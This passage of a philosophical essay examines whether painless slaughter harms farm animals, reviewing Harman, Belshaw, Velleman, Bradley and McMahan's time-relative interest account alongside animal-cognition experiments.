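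Farmers often add that their animals would never have lived if nobody had planned to slaughter them. Browning and Veit reply with the case of a retired ballerina who has a daughter purely so that the girl will continue her career, which involves a great deal of pain. The daughter owes her existence to the plan, but we can still criticise her mother for carrying it out. Once someone exists, the reason for creating them does not settle how we may treat them.

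Mund (2023), in *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, examines two principles that might turn the farmers' point into a defence of slaughter. One excuses some acts that give an individual the highest well-being it could have had. Mund finds that this often does not apply to slaughter, and it would not apply to a cow who could have lived on happily. The other excuses an act if it belongs to a practice that makes the animal better off overall. This covers humane slaughter, but Mund argues that it is false. It would be hard to defend for humans. If parents had a child only on the understanding that they could kill it painlessly at twenty, the killing would be monstrous even if they had given it twenty good years.

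### From cruelty to killing

None of this shows that anyone has to care about what Annie loses. Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, tries to close this gap by starting from something most meat-eaters already believe, that we have strong reasons not to hurt animals. By a strong reason she means one that makes an act wrong unless something justifies it. Many people think that we have reasons of this kind against causing animals intense pain but none against killing them. Harman calls this combination the Surprising Claim, and she argues against it as follows:

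1. If it is wrong to cause an animal intense pain without justification, this is partly because animals have moral status.
2. It is also partly because doing significant harm to anything with moral status is wrong without justification.
3. Painlessly killing a healthy animal in its prime does it significant harm.
4. So if it is wrong to cause an animal intense pain without justification, it is also wrong to kill a healthy animal in its prime without justification, even painlessly.

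Harman restricts the argument to animals such as dogs, cats, cows and pigs. She leaves open whether it also applies to apes, which are more sophisticated, or to fish and insects, which are less so.

The argument treats the rule against cruelty as one case of a wider rule against harm. Someone could object that pain is special because it is bad in itself, whereas a painless death contains nothing bad and only prevents good things. We usually need no excuse for failing to provide a benefit. Harman gives the example of writing an acquaintance a cheque for $200 on a whim and then tearing it up. The acquaintance misses out on the money, but Harman doesn't need to justify tearing up the cheque. Perhaps a farmer who kills a cow is also only withholding a benefit.

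Harman replies that some acts need justification even though they only deprive people of benefits. Someone who makes you permanently deaf takes away the benefit of hearing, and someone who steals your money takes away whatever good it would have done you. Neither act has to cause pain. Deafening someone differs from tearing up the cheque because the attacker actively and physically interferes with the victim, as does someone who shoots a cow.

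Harman uses "harm" more narrowly here than the deprivation account does. If harming someone is just making things go worse for them than they otherwise would, then tearing up the cheque harms the acquaintance, and making a better product harms a competitor. The claim that harming always needs justification would then be false. Her argument therefore works only if killing is more like deafening someone than like tearing up a cheque.

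Theft is the weaker of Harman's two examples. A defender of slaughter can say that the thief violates the victim's property right to the money, while a cow has no comparable right to her future. Harman allows in a note that theft may violate a right without harming its victim, and says her point is only that depriving someone of a benefit can require justification.

Suppose a farmer painlessly blinds a healthy calf for no reason. The calf adapts, feels no distress and has a pleasant life without the pleasures of sight. Most people would surely want to know why he did it, and "it didn't hurt" would not satisfy them. Perhaps they cannot help imagining a frightened calf. But if the act still seems wrong once we rule out fear, then what we take from an animal matters, as well as what we make it feel, and killing takes more than blinding does.

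If a second attacker was going to deafen you next week anyway, the first attacker still needs a justification for deafening you today, even though he deprives you of only a week of hearing. For the same reason, killing Annie might need a justification even if Solis is right about how little she had to look forward to. The need for a justification would then not depend on how much she lost.

Another reply to Harman is that moral status belongs to brief stages of an animal's life, not to the animal as a whole. Pain is bad for the stage that feels it, but a painless death would not be bad for any stage, because each one lasts only a short time anyway. Harman tests this view on a young cat that will die within days, without much discomfort, unless it has an operation. The operation will cause several days of pain and a month of serious discomfort, but the cat will then have a long and happy life.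 Almost everyone thinks a vet may operate. But if only the stages counted, the vet would be hurting one individual so that other, happier individuals could come into existence, which we do not normally allow. The operation is permissible because the same cat suffers and benefits.

This is a good reply to anyone who has taken a pet for painful treatment to save its life, because they have already treated the animal's future as worth a good deal of pain for the animal's own sake. McMahan makes a milder objection. He accepts that the cat itself is what counts but gives less weight to parts of its future to which it is only weakly connected.

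Harman assumes that we may not normally harm one animal to benefit another, just as we may not do this to people. She acknowledges that someone could reject this assumption and keep the Surprising Claim, but only by accepting that our reasons against causing animals pain are much weaker than she took them to be. Few people who object to factory farming would want to accept that.

They could also give up the Surprising Claim and still eat meat from humane farms. Harman concludes that killing a cow needs a justification, and they may think that feeding people provides one. On that view, a farmer who shot Annie for beef might not wrong her, but a farmer who shot her for no reason would, because the reason against killing her comes from her own moral status.

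## An animal without plans: whether death is bad only for those who want a future

Harman assumes that a healthy animal loses something significant when it dies. Some philosophers who condemn cruelty to animals deny this. They think that death is a loss for people because people want a future, and that an animal that never thinks about its future has nothing comparable to lose.

A hen may enjoy scratching for insects, bathing in dust and sitting in the sun without ever thinking about tomorrow. On the deprivation account, a painless death tonight is bad for such a hen if tomorrow would have been another good day. On some desire-based accounts, it is not bad for her, because she has no desires about tomorrow.

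### Categorical desires

Most of these arguments use a distinction between categorical and conditional desires that the English philosopher Bernard Williams drew in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Someone who wants a thing has a reason to avoid whatever would stop them getting it, and death would stop them getting most things. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up, therefore give a person a reason to stay alive. But conditional desires give no such reason, and McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* (1992), gives the example of wanting to scratch an itch. The person would be just as happy if the itch went away, and nobody would choose to go on living just to scratch it.

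Williams took his title from a play, later an opera, about a woman who has drunk an elixir of life and reached the age of 342. Everything bores her, and she refuses to drink the elixir again. In Williams's terms, she has no categorical desires left, so she has no reason to go on living.

Excluding the hen requires the claim that death is bad only for someone who has a categorical desire. This is much stronger than the claim that categorical desires can make death worse, which is easy to accept. Williams did not clearly commit himself to the stronger claim. McMahan notes that Williams granted some merit to Nagel's account, which does not rest on the victim's desires.

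The British philosopher Ruth Cigman applied the stronger claim to animals in *Death, Misfortune and Species Inequality* (1981). She thinks we have an obligation not to make animals suffer gratuitously, but none against killing them painlessly. In her view, to have a categorical desire, a creature must understand that death closes off a possible future forever, or must have grasped that idea and rejected it in favour of a belief in immortality. A hen presumably does neither, so by this standard it has no categorical desires.

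Bradley objects that on Cigman's view death would be no misfortune for a toddler, who doesn't understand death either. Things can be bad for individuals who cannot understand why, as lead in the drinking water is bad for a baby. Bradley also points out that Cigman's condition can make the badness of death depend on a mistake. If there is in fact an afterlife, someone who believes that death is the end meets the condition despite having misunderstood death completely, while someone who has always believed in the afterlife and never considered the alternative does not. It is hard to see why a false belief should make a person's death worse for them.

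### Belshaw's condition

Christopher Belshaw, another British philosopher, restricts the deprivation account in a 2015 book chapter, part of which appeared on AlterNet as *We Bring Animals Into this World Just to Kill Them*. He claims that death is bad for someone "in the way that matters" only if it cuts off "a good and unfolding life" that they reasonably want to live, or wanted to live earlier. He does not require them to understand death. Felling a healthy tree is bad for the tree in a sense, but that gives nobody a reason to spare it for its own sake.

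Belshaw gives two reasons for the restriction. If death is worse the more good life it takes away, then dying at two days old is worse than dying at twenty, which many people find hard to believe. He also imagines that you could either live six good months and then die, or have an operation that would radically alter your mind and give you six good years. The operation seems better on the deprivation account, but most people would hesitate, because the person enjoying those six years would hardly be them.

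These are real difficulties for the deprivation account, but they do not show that death is bad only for those who desire a future. They fit equally well with the milder view that weak psychological links to a future make losing it less bad, but still bad. McMahan holds a view of this kind.

Belshaw then applies his condition to animals. He says that squirrels do not want to go on living so that they can eat the nuts they have stored, and that hens do not want to survive to meet the farm's new cockerel. He thinks most animals' lives are a series of more or less separate episodes, and that there is no reason for regret if the series stops. He allows that some higher mammals may be exceptions.

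Belshaw repeated the argument for a wider readership six years later, in *Against Veganism* (2021). He writes that animals lack a "consciously-formulated desire for survival" and suggests whales, elephants, chimpanzees and perhaps dogs as exceptions. He compares farm animals with the clones in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, who are raised for their organs and die by their early thirties. The clones can see that others live much longer, and they can regret the years they will miss. The sheep near Belshaw's home appear not to know that dogs and cats lead long and pampered lives. This difference is a good reason to think that the clones suffer more, but it concerns what they feel before they die. Someone who dies at thirty without learning that other people reach eighty still seems to have missed fifty years.

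Petrică Nițoaia, a former shepherd, replied in Daily Philosophy's *Embracing Kindness* (2024) that many people want to go on living without ever having consciously formed the wish, and that we still respect their interest in staying alive. Nițoaia thinks we should respect an animal's interest in the same way. Belshaw answered in Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism* that a survival instinct is not enough. He says trees have one too, since they search for water with their roots and grow protective tissue over wounds, but that we have no reason to prevent a tree's death for the tree's sake.

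The comparison with trees is weaker than it looks, because a tree never enjoys anything and so its death takes away nothing that it would have found good. Belshaw accepts that animals on good farms have a high quality of life and that pain is always bad for them. If a hen's pain matters for her sake and a tree's wounds do not, that is presumably because the hen has experiences. Killing her takes away the good experiences she would have had.

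Belshaw also treats an animal's future pain very differently from its future pleasure. In the AlterNet excerpt he considers a healthy rabbit that will eventually die in agony, perhaps in the jaws of a fox. He thinks we ought to shoot it if this is our last chance, even though its life is good now. The rabbit is no more able to dread the fox than to look forward to next spring, yet he counts the future pain as a reason against its living on without counting the future pleasure as a reason for it. He could say that pain is bad whenever it occurs, whereas a missed pleasure is bad only for someone who wanted it, but this only restates the view he needs to defend.

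### The cow that wants the grass

Bradley replies that if cows have desires at all, they can have categorical ones. He first notes that people often want something only on a condition. A man may want dinner later only if he is hungry then. If he isn't, going without dinner doesn't frustrate his desire. Bradley calls the desire cancelled, as though the man had never had it. Likewise, a bedridden woman who is tired of living may want painkillers only if she is still alive to need them, and her death would cancel that desire.

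Suppose that a cow sees some grass and is walking towards it when a cannonball kills her instantly. It is implausible that she wanted the grass only on the condition that she be alive. She just wanted the grass, so death frustrates her desire. Bradley adds that anyone who doubts that cows have complicated minds should find it easier to believe in this simple desire than in a conditional one. *Concerning Cattle* gives another example, in which a cow on pasture wants nothing except to prolong her afternoon of reverie. If she consciously wants this, killing her leaves her desire unsatisfied.

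Belshaw could object that wanting grass is not the same as having a reason to want more life. But even if Bradley is right, his argument gives the cow very little protection. If death is bad for her only because she doesn't get the grass, the farmer can avoid that harm by letting her finish eating before shooting her.

In *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who is generally sceptical about the moral standing of animals, draws out a consequence of the view that what matters is satisfying individuals' present desires. On this view, if a dog is hungry and you have nothing better to do, you ought to feed it. Once it has eaten and is lying contentedly on the floor, it no longer wants anything, so killing it would not frustrate any of its desires. It is strange that the view would then permit you to kill a dog you had a duty to feed.

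### Babies, sleepers and people who would have recovered

The same problem arises with humans. McMahan observes that a baby has few categorical desires, perhaps to be held, all for something more or less immediate. A sleeping baby presumably has none. On the desire-based account, death may therefore be bad for a baby when it is awake but not at all bad when it is asleep, which McMahan calls absurd.

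A defender can reply that desires continue during sleep. A sleeping mother still wants to see her daughter grow up, although she is not thinking about it. This is a good answer for adults, but it doesn't help the baby much, because the baby has no long-term wish to keep. McMahan adds that a dog may have more categorical desires than a baby. If these desires fully explained why death is bad, a baby's death would be no worse for the baby than a dog's death is for the dog, and he thinks the baby's death is clearly worse.

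Belshaw accepts that death is not bad for babies in the way that matters. He stresses that a baby's death is very often a tragedy for the parents, but he thinks the baby has no interest in a future it does not yet want. This is consistent, but anyone who uses his argument to defend eating beef has to say the same about babies, and many people would rather give up the argument than do that.

Adults can also lack desires and plans for the future. Harman describes a person so depressed that she has none and wants to die. Her family is about to get her treatment, and she would recover and live well. If she dies today, she loses a good future, even though her death frustrates none of her plans.

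Belshaw's condition includes earlier desires partly to deal with cases like this. He says that death is bad for a depressed teenager because she used to want the life she would have had after recovering. But he admits that it is less clear what to say if she never wanted it. Suppose a girl has been severely depressed for as long as she can remember and is due to start an effective treatment on Friday. It would be very odd if dying on Thursday were worse for another girl in the same position just because she had one hopeful week when she was nine.

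Harman has another example that avoids the appeal to earlier desires. She imagines a woman who lives in the moment, enjoying life without expectations, plans or wishes about the future. Harman admits that the example is far-fetched, but this woman is the human equivalent of the hen in the sun. If an early death would be bad for the woman, something other than her desires must make it bad, and the hen could lose that too. Belshaw could deny that it would be bad for her, but that is hard to believe, since people who live this way are supposed to be enviable.

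### Desires that would have formed later

A supporter of the desire-based account could handle all these cases by counting desires that the victim would have formed later. The depressed person would have wanted many things after her treatment, and the hen would have wanted insects the next day. Bradley asks why we should care so much about the desires someone has at the moment of death and ignore those they would have had if they had lived. Even if death only cancels a desire, it may prevent the good of satisfying it.

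People often fail to want what they will later value most. McMahan gives the example of someone who agrees to have a child only because their partner wants one, and who then finds parenthood more satisfying than anything they had cared about before. This person might have known that they would change and still have felt indifferent. If they had died before the birth, they would have lost one of the best things in their life without ever having wanted it. A teenager who dies loses many things of this kind, and McMahan thinks losing them may be most of what makes the death bad.

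But counting future desires brings another difficulty, which McMahan also points out. If it is bad to prevent desires from being formed and satisfied, then failing to create a person looks worse than killing one, because someone who never exists misses a whole lifetime of satisfied desires. The obvious remedy is to count only the future desires of individuals who already exist. The hen already exists, so her death would then be bad after all, much as it is on the deprivation account.

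A supporter might still insist that death harms people in a way it does not harm hens, by frustrating their plans. Carruthers doubts that a frustrated plan is a harm at all if nobody ever feels the frustration. He imagines Astrid, who leaves the solar system forever in a rocket without a radio. Before leaving, she put up a statue of her late husband, and she dearly wants it to outlast her. A few months later, lightning destroys it. Carruthers thinks this does not harm her, because she can never know. If he is right, death is bad for people because they lose the satisfaction they would have had by living on, not because their plans go unfinished. Animals lose that satisfaction in the same way.

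Not everyone will agree about Astrid. McMahan thinks an unsatisfied desire can be bad for someone who doesn't know it is unsatisfied, and many people think a husband is worse off if his wife deceives him all his life, even if he never finds out. If they are right, a person with plans loses something that the hen does not. The hen's death would then be less bad than the person's, but that would not make it harmless.

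In *The Harms of Suffering, Confinement, and Death*, David DeGrazia reaches a similar conclusion without counting desires. He argues that death is a harm because it closes off valuable opportunities, which a cat or a newborn baby can lose without being aware of them.

### Whether a cow's good moments add up

Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), offers a more ambitious argument that death cannot harm a cow. He does not claim that death is bad only for those who want to live. He claims that something can be good or bad in itself for a creature only if the creature is capable of caring about it. The depressed person has that capacity even while she cares about nothing, so she is no objection to his view. In outline, the argument runs:

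1. Nothing is good or bad in itself for a creature that could not care about it under any conditions.
2. A cow cannot conceive of herself as lasting through time, so she cannot care about a sequence of moments or about her life as a whole.
3. So no sequence of moments, and no whole life, is better or worse for her than another.
4. Death could harm her only by making some moment worse for her or by making her life as a whole worse for her.
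5. Death makes no moment worse for her, because once she is dead she does not exist.
6. So death cannot harm her.

In the third step of his argument, Velleman concludes that a cow's good moments do not add up to anything, "not even to zero". Suppose a cow has had two pleasant afternoons. Velleman thinks we add a judgment of our own if we say that both together are better for her than one. To combine the afternoons, we have to decide whether two are worth twice as much as one, or slightly less because the pleasure was getting stale. A person can settle this by caring about how their life goes over time, but nothing in a cow's outlook settles it, so any rule we choose is arbitrary.

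He thinks people often miss this because they imagine that well-being accumulates like money. He compares well-being to unusualness. A man with red hair and a hot temper is unusual in two ways, but he is not doubly unusual if red hair and hot tempers tend to go together. We cannot work out how unusual he is overall without knowing how the two traits are related.

Bradley's example of the tortured cow counts against the third step. There may be many defensible ways to combine good and bad moments, but no sensible one ranks a life of constant torture as equal to or better than a happy one.

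Bradley suggests that the first step seems plausible because it may hold for one kind of value, the kind that doesn't reduce to the value of its parts. The value of a story of redemption doesn't reduce to the value of its separate days, in the way that the value of a school class's happiness reduces to the value of each pupil's happiness. Perhaps a creature must be able to contemplate its life to have this kind of value. It doesn't follow that it needs this ability for its good days to add up.

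Velleman considers a similar proposal, that a creature can have goods it cannot care about if they consist of goods it can care about. He rejects this because we would still need a rule for combining those goods. Without such a rule, we may not know how much better two good afternoons are than one, but that is no reason to doubt that they are better, just as someone can be sure which of two engines is louder without being able to say how much louder it is.

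A defender of Velleman could concede the torture case, because the happy future is better moment by moment, and still deny that death harms a cow. A long life is harder to compare with a short one, because the short life has no moments to set against the extra years. But euthanasia involves the same comparison. When a vet puts down a dog that faces a week of incurable agony, nearly everyone thinks death is better for the dog. Yet the dog is not better off at any moment, since it does not exist after the injection, and if its moments do not add up, the week of agony would not have made its life worse either. So Velleman's argument implies that euthanasia does the dog no good. If we reject this because the extra week would have been worse for the dog than nothing, it is hard to deny that an extra week of pleasure would have been better than nothing.

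Velleman has since written that his attitude toward death changed gradually over the twenty-odd years after the essay.

### Animals made of brief stages

One could go further than Velleman and deny that there is a lasting cow to harm. Bradley mentions the idea that each moment brings a new individual, causally but not psychologically connected to the one before. On another version, a lasting animal exists but only its brief stages have moral status. Harman objected that a vet who performs painful surgery on a young cat would then be hurting one individual in order to create other, happier ones.

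A defender of the stages view might reply that the operation benefits the whole series of stages that makes up the cat. Harman answers with an example in which Bill wants to injure you badly because this will prevent a worse injury to Gertrude, who will live a hundred years from now. Bill points out that you and Gertrude together make up an object, which he calls Thingy, and that Thingy will be better off overall. This doesn't justify hurting you, because you have moral status and Thingy has none. If only a cat's stages have moral status, the cat itself has none either, so a vet cannot justify hurting one stage by saying that the cat will benefit.

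The operation is also a problem for the other views. Velleman can agree that the cat will suffer for a month, but he cannot say that the years of contentment afterwards make its life better for the cat. On Belshaw's view, the cat's death within a few days would not be bad for it, so there seems to be little reason to put it through the pain. Belshaw more or less accepts this. He doubts whether we should put pet dogs through painful operations to extend their lives, even when those lives are good. His position is consistent, but most owners who have paid for such an operation thought they were doing it for the dog.

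### What animals remember and expect

Velleman assumes that a cow cannot conceive of herself as lasting through time, and Belshaw claims that animals live in separate episodes. Both views depend on facts about animals' minds. Experiments can partly test these claims, though they are better at showing what an animal does than how it sees its future.

Abeyesinghe, Nicol and colleagues (2005), in *Can domestic fowl, Gallus gallus domesticus, show self-control?*, gave hens a choice between two keys to peck. One key gave three seconds of access to food after a two-second wait, and the other gave 22 seconds of access after a six-second wait. The hens tended to choose the longer meal. In a 2017 review of research on chickens, cited by Nițoaia, Lori Marino takes this result as evidence that hens can weigh future outcomes. But the hens had to wait only four seconds longer, and they had learned from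 repeated trials which key gave more food, so they could have chosen it without thinking about tomorrow.

Pigs seem to remember particular events. In *Episodic-like memory in crossbred Yucatan minipigs* (2009), Kouwenberg, Walsh and colleagues let pigs explore objects whose positions differed from one setting to another. They later showed the pigs two copies of one of these objects, with one copy somewhere it had not been in that setting. The pigs spent longer investigating the misplaced copy, which suggests that they remembered what had been where on which occasion. Researchers call this memory "episodic-like" because behaviour alone cannot show whether an animal relives the event as people do.

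The best-known evidence of planning in animals comes from western scrub jays, North American birds that hide food and recover it later. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007) shut jays in two compartments on alternate mornings, always giving them breakfast in one and never in the other. After six mornings, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds nuts in the evening and let them hide the nuts in either compartment. The jays hid about three times as many in the compartment where they never got breakfast. In another test, each compartment offered a different food at breakfast, and the birds tended to store in each the food it usually lacked.

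The idea that the jays simply hid food where they remembered being hungry would not easily explain the second test, in which both compartments provided breakfast. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) tested whether jays just store whatever they want at the moment. Jays that had eaten their fill of one food still stored it once they had learned that they would want it when they recovered their stores.

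More recent work has tried to rule out the possibility that animals in memory experiments have just learned what to memorise. Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024) trained Eurasian jays to find food they had seen someone hide under one of a line of identical cups, so that only the cup's position mattered. The researchers then added distinctive markings to the cups without warning and, after a ten-minute delay, rearranged them. The jays still chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time, so they had apparently noticed the markings before they had any reason to.

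Among mammals, Mulcahy and Call (2006) found that some bonobos and orangutans took a useful tool away and brought it back up to 14 hours later, when they needed it to get food. This supports Belshaw's exception for apes. But we can't assume that cattle or hens can do what apes and jays do. Most of the evidence on cattle is about remembering places. Ksiksi and Laca (2002) found that steers could remember for weeks where they had found food they liked.

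These findings count against the broad claim that animals live entirely in the present, and so somewhat weaken the second step of Velleman's argument. They do not refute it, because he thinks a creature must have an idea of itself as an individual with a whole life in order to care about its life, and a jay could store food for tomorrow without any such idea. Belshaw could respond to better evidence about pigs by adding them to his exceptions, which would require people who eat pork to change their habits but would leave his principle intact.

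Applying Cigman's condition requires evidence about whether animals understand death. The philosopher Susana Monsó argues in *Playing Possum* (2024) that many animals may have a minimal concept of death, understanding that a dead individual no longer does what living ones do and never will again. An animal could understand this about a companion without realising that it will die too, so it might still not meet Cigman's condition.

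Experiments on memory or foresight cannot show whether a future must be wanted to be worth having, or whether a creature must be able to care about its life for that life to go well. Even if hens turned out never to think about tomorrow, Harman could still cite the woman who lives in the moment, and Bradley the cow that faces a lifetime of torture. The deprivation account requires only that the hen would have enjoyed tomorrow.

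## A sick horse: McMahan's time-relative interest account

McMahan agrees with Bradley that the hen loses something by dying tonight, but he thinks she loses less than a person would. In his view, the loss of a good life matters less if the animal's memories, desires, intentions and character would have linked it only weakly to itself in later years. Philosophers call these links psychological connectedness, and the case for their importance starts with a thought experiment about people.

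### The divided brain

Most people assume they have a special reason to care about their own future simply because it will be theirs. Derek Parfit argued that this is a mistake, and in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* McMahan counts Parfit's argument among the great philosophical insights of the twentieth century.

Parfit imagines identical triplets. One has a fatally injured body and a healthy brain. The other two have working bodies but have lost their cerebral hemispheres, the two halves of the upper brain. A surgeon puts one of the first man's hemispheres into each brother's head, and two people wake up, each with the first man's memories and character.

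A person can survive the loss of a whole hemisphere, so the man would have survived if the surgeon had transplanted only one. But he can't be both of the people who wake up, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that the man no longer exists. But he has little reason to dread the operation as he would dread death. He has the same links to each survivor as he would have had to his later self after a single transplant, and it would be strange if the success of a second transplant made the outcome as bad as death. So the links, not identity itself, must be what matters to him in staying alive.

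In ordinary life, personal identity and psychological links over time go together, but only the links come in degrees. A woman of 30 will be the same person at 31 and at 90, but at 31 she will have kept far more of her present memories, plans and traits. If these links justify concern for one's own future, it can be reasonable to care less about a future to which one has weaker links.

The divided brain case shows that someone can have reason to care about a future person without being that person. It doesn't quite prove the further claim that concern should shrink as the links weaken. Belshaw's example of the operation supports that claim more directly, since many people would hesitate to swap six good months as they are for six good years with a radically altered mind. How much less they should care about the altered future is still open.

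McMahan departs from Parfit in two ways. He thinks the psychological links must run through the same brain, so you would have no reason to care about a perfect replica's future as you care about your own. He also thinks some concern is reasonable without any such links. Suppose someone is about to erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while you remain conscious, and will then torture whoever is left. McMahan thinks you would have reason to fear the torture. In his view, continuity of consciousness alone justifies concern about extreme suffering in the immediate future, but little or no concern about distant benefits. A cow that never thinks about next year could therefore still have a strong interest in avoiding pain this afternoon.

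### The worst time to die

McMahan concludes that the strength of an individual's interest in a future good depends on how large the good would be and how strongly the individual now would be linked to itself when the good arrives. An interest here is a stake in what happens, not a wish, so a hen can have an interest in tomorrow without ever thinking about it. The time-relative interest account applies this view of interests to death.

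The main motive for the time-relative interest account is that the undiscounted deprivation account has strange results at the beginning of life, when an individual has the most to lose. If we begin to exist at conception, as most people seem to believe, the deprivation account implies that the worst possible death is that of a newly fertilised egg. McMahan points out that most people see no significant loss if something destroys a sperm and an egg just before they fuse. It is hard to believe that destroying the fertilised egg a moment later would be a terrible misfortune for someone who was never conscious.

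Choosing a later starting point doesn't remove the problem. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan suggests that we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. Without a discount, a 28-week fetus would still lose more by dying than a teenager would. McMahan argues that the teenager's death seems worse because the fetus has almost no links to the adult it would become, so the life it loses is relevantly like someone else's. As a child develops, its links to its future grow stronger and its death becomes a greater loss. Once the links stop strengthening much, death becomes less bad as fewer years remain.

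McMahan thinks most animals stay close to the infant's position all their lives. They live mostly in the present, and the good years ahead of them are fewer and less rich than a person's.

### Seventeen years discounted to one

McMahan describes his two factors in words, but a simple version of the account can be written as a sum:

Loss = (g₁ × c₁) + (g₂ × c₂) + (g₃ × c₃) + …

Here g₁ is the well-being the victim would have had in the first year after its death, g₂ the well-being in the second, and so on. Each c is a connectedness factor, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the victim at death is linked to itself in the corresponding year. On the undiscounted deprivation account, every c is 1.

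If a farmer kills the steer at three, when he would have lived well to 20, the steer loses 17 units on the deprivation account. If his connectedness factor is a half for the first year and halves every year after that, the lost years count as 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and all 17 add up to just under 1 unit. An adult human who loses 17 equally good years, with a factor that starts at 0.99 and falls by 1% a year, loses about 15.5 units.

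With such a steep discount, the length of the life ahead hardly matters. If the steer had only five good years left, he would lose 0.97 units, and the next twelve years would add only 0.03. The small chance of a sanctuary, which accounted for almost all of Annie's average loss, would contribute 0.02 units instead of 0.34.

But the halving is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the factor fell by ten per cent a year, starting at 0.9, the steer would lose about 7.5 units. The factor may not even fall steadily. In McMahan's fullest definition, quoted in *Age and Death* (Millum 2015), the strength of the links depends on how much of a mental life lasts from one time to another, how rich it is, and how far earlier and later mental states refer to each other, as a memory refers to an experience. A cow's mental life is probably much less rich than a person's and contains fewer such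 references. But at eight she may well have the temperament, fears and habits that she had at three, while a boy of fifteen may have changed a great deal by twenty. Her factor might therefore be low but fairly constant. At a constant 0.1, the steer would lose 1.7 units.

Millum's *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death* finds the difficulty even with children, whose development psychologists have studied closely. Children recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, show embarrassment by two, and start to understand at three or later that they continue to exist over time. McMahan's account doesn't settle how much weight each of these abilities should have, or how much bare sentience counts beside them. There is less evidence about cattle. The account gives a reason to think that a steer loses less than a person who loses the same years, but nobody can say how much less.

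### Tommy the horse

Harman argues that the account leads to the wrong choice about a sick horse called Tommy. Without treatment, Tommy will live comfortably for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. If he has surgery tomorrow, he will suffer much less severely for two weeks, then live healthily for another fifteen years. Harman thinks operating is clearly permissible.

She assumes that Tommy has negligible links with himself five years from now. It seems to follow that he has an interest in avoiding the two weeks of pain during recovery, but none in avoiding the later agony or in living beyond it. Suppose the pain of recovery is 3 units and the later agony is 10. If the weight of his future interests halves every year, the agony counts as about 0.3 and the extra years of life count for even less, so the surgery appears to be against his interests.

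Harman compares him with Billy, a cow whose illness, if untreated, will start to hurt very soon and build to months of agony. The account can allow surgery on Billy because his worst suffering is close. Harman thinks that both operations are permissible for the same basic reason and that the account cannot explain this.

McMahan replies that she has counted only the interests Tommy has today. Tommy will be alive in five years whether or not the vet operates, and by then he will have a strong interest in avoiding the agony because it will be imminent. Someone deciding on his behalf should consider his future interests as well as his present ones. His future interest in avoiding 10 units of suffering outweighs his present interest in avoiding 3, so the vet should operate.

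Bradley questions whether we should count only interests that will exist whatever we choose. Suppose Mikey has no interest in a certain food, and Jane tells him that he will like it. If she is right, the pleasure seems to be a reason for him to try it, even though he will have an interest in the food only if he tries it. McMahan can answer that people already have an interest in forming and satisfying new interests. Mikey has strong links with himself a minute from now, so the pleasure already matters to him. This answer applies less well to an animal whose pleasure lies years away.

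### Blinding a calf and killing it

McMahan's reply also explains why it would be wrong to blind a calf painlessly: the calf will live on, and each year it will have an interest in seeing. If blindness takes away a tenth of its well-being in each of 17 years, the calf loses 1.7 units. On the halving figures, killing it counts as a loss of only 1 unit. The account seems to imply that blinding the calf is worse for it than killing it, which is absurd if a blind calf can have a good life.

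Millum solves the human version of this puzzle. He imagines a newborn who would live for 80 years, discounts the loss from its death to a quarter, and supposes that a disability would halve the value of each year. Death is then a loss equivalent to 20 healthy years, and a lifetime of disability is a loss of 40. Millum says these figures come from two different points of view and should not be compared. When a choice decides whether the child will live at all, we should value both outcomes from its point of view as a newborn. The loss from disability is then only 10, a quarter of 40, so living with it is better than dying. In the same way, the calf loses about 0.1 from blindness and 1 from death, judged from its present point of view.

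The larger figures still apply when the choice is between two individuals. Millum imagines a hospital that can use its limited supply of a drug to save one newborn from death or another from permanent blindness. He assumes for the sake of argument that blindness halves the value of life, and on his figures, preventing the blindness does twice as much good. He accepts this, but adds that the child who would die may deserve priority for being worse off. The equivalent on a farm would be a choice between blinding one calf and painlessly killing another, and on the figures above the farmer should kill. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has reason to think the halving is too steep.

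### Suffering Now and Suffering Later

McMahan's defence of the surgery works because Tommy will be alive in five years whatever the vet does. In a note, McMahan acknowledges that Harman could add killing Tommy as an option. Tommy's later interests would then depend on the choice, and the example would have the right form for a counterexample. Owners of seriously ill horses often have that option. McMahan also gives two harder cases, in which an animal has a condition that will soon kill it painlessly unless someone treats it.

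In Suffering Now, the treatment causes moderate suffering for a few days. The animal then lives for five years neither happy nor unhappy, followed by ten years of comfort that include some of the greatest happiness it is capable of. In Suffering Later, the treatment causes moderate happiness for a few days. The animal then lives for five neutral years, suffers intensely for a few weeks and dies. If someone saves the animal, nobody will be able to prevent that later suffering.

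Suppose the experience in the first few days is worth 3 units and the later experience 20, and, for simplicity, that all 20 arrive five years from now. With the factor halving every year, those 20 units count as 20 ÷ 32, or 0.625.

In Suffering Now, 3 units of suffering outweigh 0.625 units of happiness, so it is better to let the animal die, even though the life ahead is worth 17 units overall. Spreading the happiness evenly over the ten years reduces its weight to about 0.06 units. In Suffering Later, 3 units of happiness outweigh 0.625 units of suffering, so it is better to save the animal, even though the life ahead is worth minus 17 units overall.

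The second verdict is plainly wrong. Nobody who cared about a dog would save it for a few pleasant days if they knew its life would then end in agony they could not relieve. The first looks wrong too, though McMahan thinks it may appeal to people who believe that suffering is worse for animals than death. The account has less trouble with Harman's young cat, which would recover from surgery within about a month. Its good life would begin soon enough for much of the first year to count.

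McMahan cannot repeat his reply about Tommy, because an animal that dies now will never have the later interests. He could count interests that the animal would have only if it lived. That would solve the problem in Suffering Later, since the animal would have a strong interest in avoiding the agony when it came. But its possible interest in later happiness would then also count in full, and so would a fetus's interest in the life it might have. The discount would disappear, so the account could no longer explain why very early deaths are less bad.

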